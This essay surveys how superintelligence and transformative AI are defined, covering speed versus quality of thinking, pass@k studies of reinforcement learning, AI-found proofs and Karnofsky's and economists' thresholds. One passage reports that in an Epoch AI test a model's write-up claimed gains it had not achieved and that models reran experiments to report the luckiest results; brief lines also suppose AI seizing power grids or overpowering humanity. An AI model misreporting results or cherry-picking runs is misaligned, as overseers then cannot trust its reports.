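Speeding up one mind has different effects from adding more minds. *Superintelligence 5* gives the example of looking up a fact on the internet. A person working at ten times normal speed would find it in a tenth of the time, but ten ordinary people searching in parallel would find it only a little sooner than one. The post concludes that a fast mind can usually match a comparable group, except that a group may bring a wider range of knowledge and approaches.

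The AI researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares point out in *Is intelligence a meaningful concept?* that humans have won seventy-seven Nobel Prizes in Chemistry over the last thirty years and chimpanzees have won none. Nobody thinks chimpanzees would catch up if they had more time or if there were more of them.

What separates humans from chimpanzees is less clear. Yudkowsky and Soares note in *Isn't ChatGPT already a general intelligence?* (2025) that human brains seem broadly similar to chimpanzee brains but are three to four times larger. According to Scientific American's *The Emergence of Intelligence*, a flattened human cerebral cortex would cover four sheets of typing paper, and a chimpanzee's would cover one. The article argues that a purely quantitative explanation is incomplete and that human intelligence arose mainly by refining some specialisation, such as language.

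Even if brain size explained the whole difference between humans and chimpanzees, that would not show that more thinking is enough. A chimpanzee that lived four times as long would have more time to think, but it would not gain the different way of thinking that comes with a bigger brain. Similarly, training a larger AI model can produce one that finds new kinds of pattern, which is a gain in quality even though it came from spending more on computers. Running the old model for longer adds only quantity. Yudkowsky and Soares do not claim to know whether AI needs more scale or some missing component to reach human generality. In mid-2025, they guessed that GPT-5 relied on a huge volume of shallow memorised patterns for tasks where a child uses "deeper mental gears".

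### What a million attempts can buy

The value of extra attempts is easy to calculate. Suppose a system has probability p of solving a problem each time it tries, and makes N independent attempts. The chance that every attempt fails is (1 − p)^N, so the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)^N

If each attempt at a problem has a one-in-a-million chance of success, a million attempts give a 63% chance of solving it. If the chance per attempt is one in a trillion, a million attempts give only about a one-in-a-million chance, and the system would need a trillion attempts to reach 63%. At a dollar per attempt, a 63% chance costs a million dollars for the first problem and a trillion for the second.

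When N times p is small, the formula gives approximately N times p. A system that becomes a thousand times more likely to succeed on each attempt therefore gains as much as one that makes a thousand times more attempts. But money, chips and electricity limit N, whereas p can be arbitrarily small on a hard enough problem. The formula also overstates the benefit of more attempts, because it assumes they are independent. Copies of one model have the same training and tend to make the same mistakes, so an assumption that causes one copy to fail may cause all of them to fail.

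Searching for an unknown pattern raises the same difficulty. A pattern that takes L bits to describe is one of 2^L possibilities. With nothing to indicate which possibilities to try first, the work of a blind search doubles with each extra bit. Going from 40-bit patterns to 60-bit patterns therefore takes about a million (2^20) times as much work, and those 20 bits amount to two and a half characters of ordinary computer text. Genewein and colleagues conservatively estimate that effective compute, which combines spending on hardware with improvements in chips and algorithms, grows about tenfold a year. Ten years of that growth would multiply it by ten billion, enough for a blind search to find patterns about 33 bits longer.

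People who are good at finding things don't search blindly. A twelve-letter password has 26^12 possibilities, or about 95 million billion. Someone who suspects that the password consists of two common words from a list of 5,000 has only 25 million to try. If they are right, a blind guesser with a machine a million times faster would still need about 3,800 times as long to try every possibility.

Quality in this sense means a better starting guess about where to look. If a system's experience leads it to give the right answer a probability of one in 25 million, it will need roughly 25 million tries, however long the answer is. But the guess has to suit the problem. Someone working from a word list will never find a password that is a random string. Quality also does not have to be general, since a mind with excellent guesses about physics might have terrible ones about people.

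### When quantity is enough

Extra attempts help most when there is a reliable way to check the answers. Without one, a million attempts produce a million answers with no way to choose between them. Extra attempts also help more when the task divides into parts that can be checked separately. A lock with ten dials of ten digits has ten billion combinations, but if each dial clicks when it reaches the right digit, a burglar needs at most a hundred tries.

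Some tasks in AI research are like this. The company Prime Intellect had AI agents look for ways to train a small language model in fewer steps. The agents started from a baseline that took 3,290 steps to reach a set level of error, and the latest claimed record at the time was 2,600. An agent can make a change, count the steps, and keep whatever helps. It can combine several small gains without understanding why each change worked.

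Evolution is the most impressive example of quantity turning into quality. Natural selection has no insight, but it preserves small changes that help their carriers survive, and over a few billion years it produced human beings. This is a difficulty for anyone who thinks that quantity can never turn into quality, but less of one for the claim that it can't with a realistic amount of effort. Vinge observed that people can run "what if" scenarios in their heads, and so solve many problems thousands of times faster than natural selection can.

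Bostrom also argues that each form of superintelligence could eventually build the others. *Superintelligence 5* describes this as a difference between "direct reach", the tasks a system can do itself, and "indirect reach", which includes tasks it can do by first creating something better suited to them. The three forms differ in direct reach but have the same indirect reach. A million fast human minds might design a better kind of mind, if one exists and they are able to find it. Vinge's dog could not start, because the project requires ideas it does not have. More thinking can therefore lead to better thinking for thinkers who are already able to improve their own methods.

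How quickly it does so is uncertain. A commenter on *Superintelligence 5* counted significant advances in science and technology and found that the number per scientist fell by a factor of between 1,000 and 10,000 from 1800 to 2000, while the number of scientists rose by about as much, so the total hardly changed. The commenter blamed the way science is organised, since researchers cannot read or use most of what their colleagues produce. Others replied that earlier scientists had already made the easy discoveries. One of them, who had worked on graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick, said that each experiment in the field had to be far more complicated than the last.

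The count of significant advances is weak evidence for either explanation. People who compile such lists tend to include a similar number from each period, so the total would look flat even if science had sped up enormously. The graphene story is better evidence that a constant rate of discovery can require a growing amount of work, though it covers only one field.

### The objection that only the equipment is super

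Some critics think "superintelligence" is a misleading word because such a system would have superior equipment, not superior intelligence. Genewein and colleagues list six advantages of digital minds that grow with computing power: faster input and output, faster internal processing, larger memory, the ability to move between computers, perfect copying, and high-bandwidth sharing of experience. The critics would say that each of these advantages, however large, is only better equipment for the same kind of thinking.

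The argument continues that any expert can explain any idea to a motivated learner with enough time. If a machine produced a "proof" that no mathematician could ever follow, nobody would have grounds to call it a proof. The dangers of advanced AI would therefore be familiar, such as a badly chosen goal or an overlooked error, made worse by speed, scale and authority over things like power grids. Some versions add that any mind can deal with limited information and resources only through a fixed set of basic operations, and that humans already have all of them.

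The physicist David Deutsch, who founded quantum computing, argues more rigorously in Patel's podcast interview *David Deutsch* that speed and memory are the only limits hardware places on human thought. His reason is that the brain is Turing-complete, meaning it can run any program a computer can, given enough time and memory. People can extend both speed and memory. If somebody builds a computer that thinks faster than the brain, people can use the same technology to speed up their own thinking.

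Deutsch then considers whether some thoughts require special hardware, as the astronomer Martin Rees suggests when he compares humans facing deep reality with apes facing quantum mechanics. Deutsch replies that this hardware would be a kind of computer, connected to the rest of the brain by electrical and chemical signals. An artificial device that sent the same signals would do the same job, so a person without the hardware could have such a device added. Deutsch concludes that humans and AGI have the same range, and that no concept is inherently beyond human comprehension.

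The interviewer, Dwarkesh Patel, objected that more than a fifth of American adults score at the lowest level of a national literacy test, and asked whether those adults could have invented an algorithm for quantum computers. Deutsch answered that differences on this scale are in software, by which he means knowledge, culture and what people want to learn, and that only severe dysfunction comes from hardware. He thinks an ape could have a fully human intellect if somebody installed the program by making intricate changes to its neurons.

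The argument leaves out the importance of the program. If the program accounts for most of the difference between an ape and a person, faster hardware alone would not make up that difference. Bostrom (1997) illustrates this in *Genius dogs*, an email to a discussion list. Trainers teach twenty poodles to carry out the basic operations of a Turing machine by pushing with a paw in response to coloured lights. The trainers then upload the dogs' brains to a gigantic computer and have the dogs carry out a superintelligent program, one instruction at a time. Whenever a bored dog makes a mistake, the others outvote it. The system would perform feats of genius, but only because somebody had given it the program, and speeding up twenty ordinary poodles would not produce the same result.

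The claim about basic operations has the same weakness, because a complete set of operations can still be combined badly. A chess program that plays at random and one that beats the world champion use the same small set of processor instructions when they run on the same laptop.

Deutsch's conclusion also concerns what people could understand eventually. He grants that nobody could solve some travelling salesman problems, which ask for the shortest route through a list of cities, within the age of the universe. Both the blind password guesser and the one with the word list will finish "in principle". Definitions of superintelligence compare a system with people as they are, or in Genewein and colleagues' case with experts using the tools of 2010, so it matters a great deal whether an idea takes a year or a billion years to find. People might one day upgrade their brains, but that does not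 help them in the meantime.

The objection does succeed against the more extreme claim that a superintelligence would have thoughts no human could follow, even with unlimited time and paper. The comparison with chimpanzees does not establish that claim, because people, unlike chimpanzees, can read an explanation, and following an idea is usually much easier than finding it.

Better equipment might even hinder better thinking. Genewein and colleagues discuss the machine-learning researcher Neil Lawrence's argument that humans form deep models of the world because they can communicate so little of what they think, which forces them to summarise. Lawrence argues that a machine that can transmit everything has less need for abstractions and may never learn to form them. Genewein and colleagues reply that models trained on human data seem to pick up human abstractions, at least to some degree,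 but they are unsure whether this is enough.

### Does reinforcement learning find new solutions?

Experiments on reinforcement learning come close to testing the distinction directly. During training, a language model attempts many problems, a program checks the answers, and the training makes the successful kinds of attempt more likely. Researchers compare the trained model with the "base" model it started from using pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. If training only makes the model more reliable at what it could already do, pass@1 should rise while pass@k for large k stays about the same. If training adds new solutions, pass@k for large k should rise too.

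Yue and colleagues (2025) started the current dispute with *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They found that standard training often improved a model's success rate on a single attempt (pass@1) but did not expand the set of problems it could solve in many attempts, and sometimes shrank that set.

*What Broke & Why* (2026) later found the same pattern in Qwen3-14B, a mid-sized open model. Training raised the model's success rate on a single attempt by 2.1 percentage points, but its success rate within 64 attempts fell from 66.7% to 63.3%. The trained model mostly used its usual approaches and rarely tried the less common ones that occasionally worked.

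*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) looked at 29 school mathematics problems that a small model got wrong before training and right afterwards. Given 64 attempts at each, the untrained model solved all 29, and its average success rate on a single attempt was already 23.5%. In another experiment, 2,000 further steps of training raised accuracy from 30.0% to 40.8%, which the paper describes as a modest but genuine gain in reasoning.

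*KARL* (2026) reports an apparently opposite result. After three rounds of training, an AI agent's best score in two attempts was higher than the base model's best score in sixteen. The paper presents this as evidence that the agent learned to solve problems that the base model could not. But the same result could occur if training only made the agent succeed more often on problems the base model could already solve. For example, if training raised the chance of success on each attempt from 3% to 25%, the trained model would succeed within two attempts 44% of the time, while the base model would succeed within sixteen only 39% of the time. Comparing the models over many more than sixteen attempts would be more informative.

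*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) compared a model before and after training, with 256 attempts at each problem. During training, the model became able to solve some problems that it could not solve at first, but it increasingly lost the ability to solve others as training went on. Training only on problems with no successes in eight attempts raised pass@256 above the base model's. Training on problems that the model already solved often could lower pass@256.

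This is compatible with *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026), even though that paper argues that standard training cannot get past the boundary because problems the model never solves provide no reward to learn from. Failing eight times does not mean that success is impossible. A model with a 1% chance of success per attempt fails eight times in a row 92% of the time, but will still succeed occasionally if it keeps trying. For problems with a much smaller chance of success, the paper argues that the model needs outside structure, such as a sequence of easier problems, before rewards can teach it anything.

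The order of training also matters. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) found that reinforcement learning only sharpened a model that had already studied worked solutions to the same questions. Without that earlier stage, reinforcement learning raised both pass@1 and pass@32. A survey, *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), concludes that training sharpens a model's choices on problems it can already solve and may produce new behaviour near the limit of its ability.

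These studies classify solutions as inside or outside the base model's range, but that boundary depends on how many attempts the researchers make. A language model gives nearly every possible text some tiny probability, so with unlimited attempts almost nothing would be outside its range. At 256 attempts, a problem with a one-in-a-thousand chance of being solved on each attempt looks unsolvable 77% of the time, and one with a chance of 10^−12 looks unsolvable practically always. Training that raised the 10^−12 chance to 1% would count as "sharpening" in principle, but it would cut the average number of attempts per success from a trillion to a hundred, which would be odd to call a mere gain in reliability. The studies show that reinforcement learning often makes small models more reliable without widening their range. They are much weaker evidence about the largest models of 2026, or about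 whether training can turn hopeless problems into feasible ones.

### The proofs of 2026 and a training method that AI did not find

By late 2026, AI had solved problems that human researchers had failed to solve for decades. Genewein and colleagues mention several results besides the Navier–Stokes proof, including a proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, which concerns the limits of quantum speed-ups, and hundreds of mathematical manuscripts that OpenAI generated in a single batch. Many of the manuscripts were in Lean, a language that lets a computer check proofs. OpenAI's and Anthropic's models also refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis.

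That hypothesis concerned the time needed to solve 3-SAT, a logic problem in which a solver has to set n true-or-false switches so that a long list of conditions all hold. Trying every setting takes up to 2^n steps. Researchers had found much faster methods, but their running time still grew exponentially with n, and under the hypothesis this would be true of any method. The AI-generated algorithms avoid exponential growth. On large enough problems, such an algorithm running on an old computer will finish before an exponential one running on any faster machine. At least for this problem, a better method can therefore do what no fixed increase in speed can.

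It is harder to tell whether the *discovery* of the algorithm came from quality or quantity. The models cannot have searched blindly, because a one-page proof of 2,000 characters is one of about 2^16,000 possible texts. They must have had very good guesses about where to look, many of them learned from human mathematics. But we cannot tell from a proof how many attempts failed before it. Genewein and colleagues place these results among tasks that current models can do only with a great deal of money and computing power, which suggests that quantity played a large part. A model whose guesses were no better than a good mathematician's might have found the same proofs if it had many more attempts and an automatic checker.

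*A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (Anthropic, October 2026) reports that an internal Claude model found the core algorithm with no human input. *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Lance Fortnow, October 2026) reports that researchers posted simpler proofs within days. People had failed to find the idea for more than twenty years, but once they had it, they could evidently understand and improve on it, as Deutsch would expect.

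AI did much worse in a test of whether it could invent a training method. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes how the research group Epoch AI gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 a task that human researchers had recently solved with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a technique in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen the paper on this technique. Each had 3,000 hours of AI chip time, no internet access, and instructions to find a new method that beat a strong baseline.

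On a generous assessment, Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gain, but it slowed training, and adjusting for this reduced the figure to 15%. Even that small gain seemed to come from copying earlier methods. Fable 5's technique did not improve performance, although its write-up reported that it had. Both models also reran nearly identical experiments and reported the luckiest results. Fable 5's notes described the reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints".

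The reruns show how extra attempts can mislead when the check is noisy. If a useless method's scores vary at random, the best of twenty runs will on average be almost two standard deviations above the mean, even though the method has not improved. A Lean proof either passes or fails, so even a million attempts will not produce a passing proof of a false theorem. This may partly explain why AI has done so much better at mathematics than at inventing training methods.

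GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 had probably seen the paper in training but still did not match its results, and neither did Fable 5 when Epoch AI gave it the text. Owen and Bye infer that carrying out ideas is a bottleneck, as well as coming up with them. The human standard is demanding, because it is a single published success chosen from all the methods that researchers have tried. A human team with the same budget and no knowledge of the answer might have failed too. Still, thousands of dollars' worth of computing did not make up for whatever the models lacked on this task.

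### One scale or two

If quality and quantity are both real, two systems may have no single order. Suppose one system makes a million quick attempts a day and another makes ten careful ones:

| | Fast system | Careful system |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts per day | 1,000,000 | 10 |
| Routine problem: chance per attempt | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100 |
| Routine problem: chance within a day | 99.995% | 9.6% |
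| Hard problem: chance per attempt | 1 in a trillion | 1 in 1,000 |
| Hard problem: chance within a day | 0.0001% | 1.0% |

The fast system is about ten times as likely as the careful one to solve the routine problem, but the careful one is about ten thousand times as likely to solve the hard one. The universal intelligence score would give each system a single number, and their ranking would depend on how the two problems were weighted. Genewein and colleagues describe intelligence as a continuum while accepting that real systems' abilities may be uneven along it. An ability definition can handle this by requiring superiority on virtually every task, including hard ones, or by stating how much time and computing each system gets. Otherwise, a company could get its system to pass many tests by buying more chips.

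Someone who defines superintelligence by its consequences has less need to settle whether better thinking differs from more thinking. In *Is intelligence a meaningful concept?*, Yudkowsky and Soares use "intelligence" to mean the ability to predict and steer the world, whatever process produces it. If an AI did world-class research thousands of times faster than the best scientists, they write, the effects would be enormous even if people objected, perhaps correctly on some definitions, that it was not truly intelligent. Even if Picklock finds software flaws only by fast, repetitive search, it can still take over a country's power grid. The writer Holden Karnofsky likewise argues that a huge number of AI copies with roughly human ability could overpower humanity.

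The dispute affects predictions of when a system will meet a consequence-based definition. If more thinking is enough, a government or company could build such a system by running today's models on more computers, and forecasters should watch the supply of chips. If better thinking is needed, they should pay more attention to whether new models can solve problems that older ones could not solve in any practical number of attempts.

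## Definitions by effects on the economy and society

The best-known outcome definition, that of *transformative AI*, began as a way for a charitable funder to decide what to spend money on.

Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, roughly defines transformative AI as AI that sets off a change comparable to the industrial revolution or the agricultural one, or an even more significant change. The funder Open Philanthropy was then about to make the risks of advanced AI a major priority. Its staff compared causes by how many people each one affected and how deeply, so Karnofsky looked for the most significant developments in history and asked whether AI could match them. He chose the two revolutions, which he believed had permanently changed the nature of civilisation.

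Karnofsky admitted that this leaves a great deal to judgement, so he added a more detailed definition. Under this one, AI is transformative if it fits at least one of the following descriptions:

- *Research*: AI systems that could do everything human scientists do, without human help, to develop another technology that people eventually credit as the main driver of a transition on that scale.
- *Work*: AI systems that could do the tasks behind most of the world's full-time jobs in 2016, or behind more than half of its wages, unaided and at roughly the cost of employing people.
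- *AI-centred technology*: surveillance, autonomous weapons or something similar that becomes advanced enough to be the main driver of such a transition itself.

The detailed version is only partly an outcome definition, because its description of work concerns what systems can do and what they cost, whether or not anyone uses them. Archive, the system that beat every expert and was then locked in a safe, could meet it while still in the safe if it was cheap enough to run and could do enough of the world's paid work. Karnofsky says neither definition strictly implies the other, although he thinks anything that met the detailed one would quite likely meet the rough one too.

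Karnofsky wanted a term that would include AI that lacked the full range of human abilities. A system might read the scientific literature, propose hypotheses and design experiments well enough to speed up technology as much as the industrial revolution did, and still be bad at everything else. Its benefits and risks could differ from those of a superintelligence and still deserve a funder's attention. He put the chance of transformative AI within twenty years at 10% or more, partly because he thought AI could meet this broad definition in many ways, some of which did not involve replicating most of what a human brain does.

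### How large a change

Most people who came across Open Philanthropy's rough definition of transformative AI misunderstood its scale. Muehlhauser (2019), in *What Open Philanthropy means by "transformative AI"*, attributes this partly to talk of a "fourth industrial revolution", which sounds similar but usually refers to a much smaller change. To show the intended scale, he charted six measures of human empowerment and well-being across recorded history. On these measures, the transition after the first industrial revolution was far larger than the effect of the Black Death, the Scientific Revolution, either world war, or the supposed second and third industrial revolutions.

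In a footnote, Muehlhauser explained that he thought there was a decent chance that developments within a few decades would more or less "lock in" AI's effect, though he did not expect the full effect to have occurred by then. He compared this to the industrial revolution, whose eventual impact may have been all but guaranteed by 1810, when most of it was still to come.

Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019), in *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, compared four definitions of transformative AI and found them all somewhat ambiguous. Karnofsky's definition and a similar one by Zhang and Dafoe refer to the industrial revolution without explaining what would be comparable to it. An earlier definition by Dafoe covers advanced AI that could lead to radical changes in welfare, wealth or power, but doesn't specify how large a change must be to count as radical. Horowitz's covers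 AI that goes beyond a narrow task but falls short of superintelligence, which could include almost anything.

Karnofsky's rough definition requires a transition to happen, Dafoe's requires only that one could happen, and Horowitz's does not include any effects. So when two people disagree about when transformative AI will arrive, one may be predicting an event and the other a level of ability.

Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone propose replacing the single term with three levels. Every level requires *practically irreversible* change, meaning change that no group could undo, whatever its will, knowledge and resources. Electricity qualifies because removing it now would probably cause catastrophic loss of life. The levels differ in how many parts of life the change reaches and how extreme it is.

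| Level | Change it could cause | Historical parallel | Possible AI route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrowly transformative | Irreversible, mainly in one domain | Nuclear weapons' effect on warfare | Mass surveillance, drone swarms |
| Transformative | Irreversible, across most important aspects of life | Electricity, the internal combustion engine | Practical language interfaces, automated decision-making |
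| Radically transformative | As above, and extreme enough to transform measures of human progress and well-being | The agricultural and industrial revolutions | Systems that do most economically relevant tasks |

Karnofsky's transformative AI belongs in the bottom row. The top row sets a much lower threshold, which Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone think the AI of their day might have met through wider use alone. A change can be irreversible without being important. They mention the QWERTY keyboard, which was patented in 1878 and has been hard to replace ever since.

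### Growth thresholds

Economists have tried to quantify "comparable to the industrial revolution". In *The Economics of Transformative AI*, Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal report one proposal, which would define AI as transformative if real output (the inflation-adjusted value of what an economy produces) grew by at least 30% a year. That is about ten times the average growth rate in the industrial age.

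Output that grows at an annual rate *g* doubles every ln 2 / ln(1 + *g*) years. World output would double in about 23 years if it grew by 3% a year, and in about 2.6 years if it grew by 30%.

| Growth per year | Doubling time | Output after 10 years | Output after 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 23.4 years | 1.3 times | 1.8 times |
| 12.2% | 6.0 years | 3.2 times | 10 times |
| 30% | 2.6 years | 13.8 times | 190 times |

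The industrial revolution would not meet this threshold, since growth in the industrial age has averaged only about 3%. The threshold makes more sense as a comparison of accelerations: growth was very slow for most of earlier history, and a rise from 3% to 30% would be a jump similar to the one that industrialization brought. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also say that the transition caused by transformative AI would be much faster than the earlier revolutions, a condition absent from Karnofsky's definition. If AI changed society as much as steam and factories did but took a century to do so, it would meet Karnofsky's rough definition, even though the economy might never come near 30% growth.

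A simulation by one of the same economists suggests that a threshold of 30% annual growth may be too high, because wages could collapse before growth reached it. Korinek (2024), in *The Economics of Transformative AI*, describes work with Donghyun Suh in which transformative AI arrives within 5 to 20 years. US output grows a little more than tenfold over two decades, an average of just over 12% a year. Workers' earnings rise at first and then fall almost to nothing.

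A growth threshold would detect a huge expansion in what people buy and sell, provided that statisticians measured it properly, but not a change in who holds power. If Picklock, the system that can only break into computers, seized a country's banks and power grid, output would probably fall. The threshold would also miss better health or a loss of meaning, except through any resulting spending. Brynjolfsson and colleagues stress that welfare depends on such things as well as on consumption.

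An economy could also meet the threshold without AI. Suppose a war cuts a country's output from 100 to 70, and the next year output recovers to 91. The economy has grown by 30%, but it is still smaller than before the war. A sensible threshold would require several years of growth beyond the previous peak. AI's measured effect on output so far is much smaller than this, so nobody has yet had to settle such details.

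Brynjolfsson and colleagues don't expect any single indicator to have a sharp boundary. They would also follow wages, energy use, interest rates, the emergence of new industries and the share of income that goes to workers. They are wary of another popular marker, the share of human tasks that AI can do, because the list of tasks keeps changing. Machines have probably taken over more than 80% of what people did in 1800, yet people still have plenty of work. Karnofsky avoids this problem by fixing the list at the jobs of 2016, and Genewein and colleagues avoid it by limiting their human experts to the technology of 2010. A list fixed in 1800 would have given a reasonable answer, since the machines that took over most of that work brought about an industrial revolution.

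### The OpenAI and Microsoft threshold

For several years, a contract between OpenAI and Microsoft included an economic threshold of this kind. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, traces the provision, under which Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI achieved AGI. OpenAI's charter defined AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Because so much money was at stake, the companies needed a more concrete definition.

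In December 2024, the news site The Information reported that Microsoft and OpenAI had agreed the year before on a definition of AGI based on profits. OpenAI would achieve AGI only when it had developed systems with the "ability to generate" the maximum total profits to which its earliest investors were entitled, about $100 billion. According to The Decoder, this was in addition to a requirement to outperform humans at most commercially valuable work. OpenAI was losing money at the time and did not expect an annual profit until 2029.

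The $100 billion was a limit on investors' returns, and nothing in the reports suggests that anyone had estimated what a machine with human-level abilities would earn. Bloomberg's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026) describes planning documents from early 2023 in which Microsoft targeted a similar return for itself. The company had invested about $13 billion by then.

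As a test for AGI, the profit figure could produce both false positives and false negatives. An ordinary product that earned $10 billion a year would reach the total in ten years, so the definition relied mainly on the ability requirement to exclude such products. A far more capable system might earn very little if equally good rivals drove prices down to cost. Willison quotes a joke by the financial columnist Matt Levine in which OpenAI's superintelligence solves all of humanity's problems, capitalism ends, and nobody needs Microsoft products.

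The reported wording also refers to the *ability* to generate profits, which need not mean profits already earned. Read literally, it is closer to a power definition than to an outcome definition, and the companies could have argued for years about whether a system had that ability before it earned the profits.

In October 2025, Microsoft (2025) announced that, under a revised agreement, an independent panel of experts would verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. Less now depended on the panel's decision, because Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's models would last through 2032 even if AGI came sooner. OpenAI would still share revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified AGI. A joint statement in February 2026 left the contractual definition of AGI in place.

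Then, in April 2026, Microsoft (2026) announced that OpenAI's payments would continue through 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", up to a total cap. Microsoft's licence still runs through 2032 but is no longer exclusive. The announcement does not mention AGI. Willison and the analyst firm Directions on Microsoft (2026) conclude that the AGI clause is gone.

Fixed dates and a cap on payments have therefore replaced a profit test and a panel. This counts against using AGI as a trigger in contracts, because nobody can dispute a date such as the end of 2030. But the companies had other reasons to renegotiate, and the same deal let OpenAI sell all its products through rival cloud providers.

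### Recognising the change too late

A government could not use Karnofsky's rough definition as a warning, because a new industrial revolution would be well under way before anyone could confirm that AI had caused it. Relying on growth figures would hardly be quicker. If statisticians waited for three years of 30% growth to rule out a temporary rebound, the economy would by then be 2.2 times its original size.

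One reply, suggested by Muehlhauser's remark about 1810, is to date transformative AI from the moment its effects become practically certain. This gives an earlier date, but probably no one in 1810 could have known that the industrial revolution's effects were guaranteed. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone define all three of their levels by *potential* impact, because nobody can be certain in advance what a type of AI will do. An examiner could apply that definition early, but only by predicting effects that have not happened, as with any power definition.

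Share prices and interest rates might give early signs of these effects. Brynjolfsson and colleagues include them among their indicators because they respond to what investors expect. But investors can be wrong, and Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone warn that a sudden technical advance could have radical effects without a lesser transformation first.

The objection is less damaging if the definition is meant to make forecasts precise, because people then only need to be able to agree eventually on whether the event happened. The forecaster still has to say which date counts. Muehlhauser describes Open Philanthropy's 10% forecast as being about whether someone *develops* transformative AI by 2036. If a company released a system in 2035 and the resulting boom came in 2045, the event would have happened by the deadline, but nobody could confirm it for a decade.

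### Giving AI the credit

Even if output starts growing by 30% a year, AI may be only part of the reason. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone find no clear evidence that any single technology has ever caused change on this scale by itself. Clusters of technologies seem to have done so, perhaps together with other social factors. Historians disagree about how much the steam engine contributed to the industrial revolution.

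Karnofsky's detailed definition allows for this by requiring AI, or a technology AI developed, to be the most significant driver rather than the only one. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone add that AI is arguably a method that produces a cluster of technologies, including language processing, computer vision and robot learning. It could therefore fill the role that several inventions filled in the past.

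These replies work when AI contributes much more than anything else, but not when two causes depend on each other. Suppose an economy would grow by 3% a year with neither AI nor a new source of cheap energy, by 5% with either one alone, and by 30% with both. Removing either one when both are present would cut growth by 25 percentage points. Crediting each with 25 points would then account for 50 points of an increase that was only 27. We can't calculate which was the more significant driver, because the economy needed both to grow that fast.

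Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that economists might develop methods to isolate AI's contribution to growth. Those methods would have to estimate how the economy would have grown without AI, which becomes harder as more of the economy uses it. It is easier to answer the looser question of whether anything on this scale would have happened around that time without AI. In the example it would not have, so the definition could reasonably count AI as transformative, provided it could also count cheap energy.

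### Adoption, politics and law

An outcome definition might count an AI system as transformative in one country and not in another, even if both bought identical copies in the same year. This could happen if hospitals and factories reorganised themselves around the system in the first country, but licensing rules kept it out of them in the second. Morris and colleagues would see this as a reason to judge systems by their potential.

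A system can become transformative without changing. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone note that mass surveillance was already possible for anyone with enough money, and that politics, more than technology, would determine whether it irreversibly strengthened authoritarian governments. Widely useful inventions also tend to raise productivity only after people have improved them and developed complementary inventions.

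One reply is that adoption is what many people need to know about. If no firm is allowed to use a system, a labour ministry planning for mass unemployment gains little from learning that the system could replace accountants. Brynjolfsson and colleagues argue that looking at economic effects also shows how much institutions and policies shape them, as they did in earlier technological revolutions.

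This is a good defence for the labour ministry but a poor one for a safety regulator. If a regulator blocked a dangerous system in time, then under an outcome definition the system would never have counted as transformative, and a critic could cite that as proof that the ban was unnecessary. The problem comes from applying the definition to one system. "The industrial revolution" names a period, and nobody asks whether a particular steam engine achieved it. Transformative AI works better as a description of how AI as a whole changes a society over time. Those changes could come from many separate services that no one would call superintelligent.

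### Choosing which effects count

Defining superintelligence by economic output means deciding that output matters more than, say, friendship or the survival of small languages. Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart (2024), in *Unsocial Intelligence*, argue that every definition of AGI depends on such judgements, whether or not the people proposing it admit this. They describe intelligence as a "thick" concept, like health, that both describes and evaluates, so calling behaviour intelligent is partly calling it good.

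OpenAI's charter measures AGI against economically valuable work, which treats other work as less valuable. The AI researcher Nils Nilsson proposed an "employment test" based on how many ordinary jobs machines could do acceptably, and the AI executive Mustafa Suleyman proposed asking an AI to turn $100,000 into $1 million within several months. None of these measures would include a parent's care for a child at home, although they would include the same care if a nursery charged for it.

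Blili-Hamelin and colleagues write about AGI, but their point applies equally to transformative AI. In Korinek's simulation, total output grows tenfold while workers' earnings nearly vanish. People would call this a boom or a disaster depending on whether they care about production or wages, but they would probably agree that a transformation had occurred. They might disagree about whether an AI was transformative if it left output and wages unchanged but let a government read every citizen's messages.

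The same objection applies to ability definitions, because choosing tests involves value judgements just as choosing economic indicators does. For example, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues point out that Morris and colleagues leave physical tasks out of their levels without explaining why, which places mental work above manual work. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues don't regard such judgements as flaws, but they want people to state them openly and settle them more democratically than a few large companies would.

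Karnofsky says he cares about how many people a change affects and how deeply. People can disagree about what counts as deep, but once they agree on the measures, how much those measures change is a factual question that does not depend on whether the change is welcome. AI that permanently impoverished most of the world would be as transformative as AI that cured the world's diseases.

### What superintelligence adds

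Karnofsky intended transformative AI to be mostly a broader term than superintelligence. He thought that anything fitting Bostrom's definition could probably do most of the world's paid work, and would therefore be likely to bring about a transition. But AI could also transform the world through a few abilities, without being superintelligent. For example, a surveillance system that could interpret everything its cameras recorded might do so even if it couldn't hold a conversation.

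The classes do not nest perfectly. Archive is superintelligent by an ability definition but has transformed nothing. Horowitz's definition stops short of superintelligence, so under it no system could be both superintelligent and transformative.

Economic growth is an especially poor guide to superintelligence. Korinek argues that labour limits what the economy can produce, because firms can build more machines and factories but cannot manufacture more workers. If AI and robots could do human work, firms could multiply them like any other equipment, which would remove the limit and accelerate growth. This would require only human-level intelligence that is cheap to copy. Growth of 30% a year would therefore not prove that any AI was more intelligent than a person.

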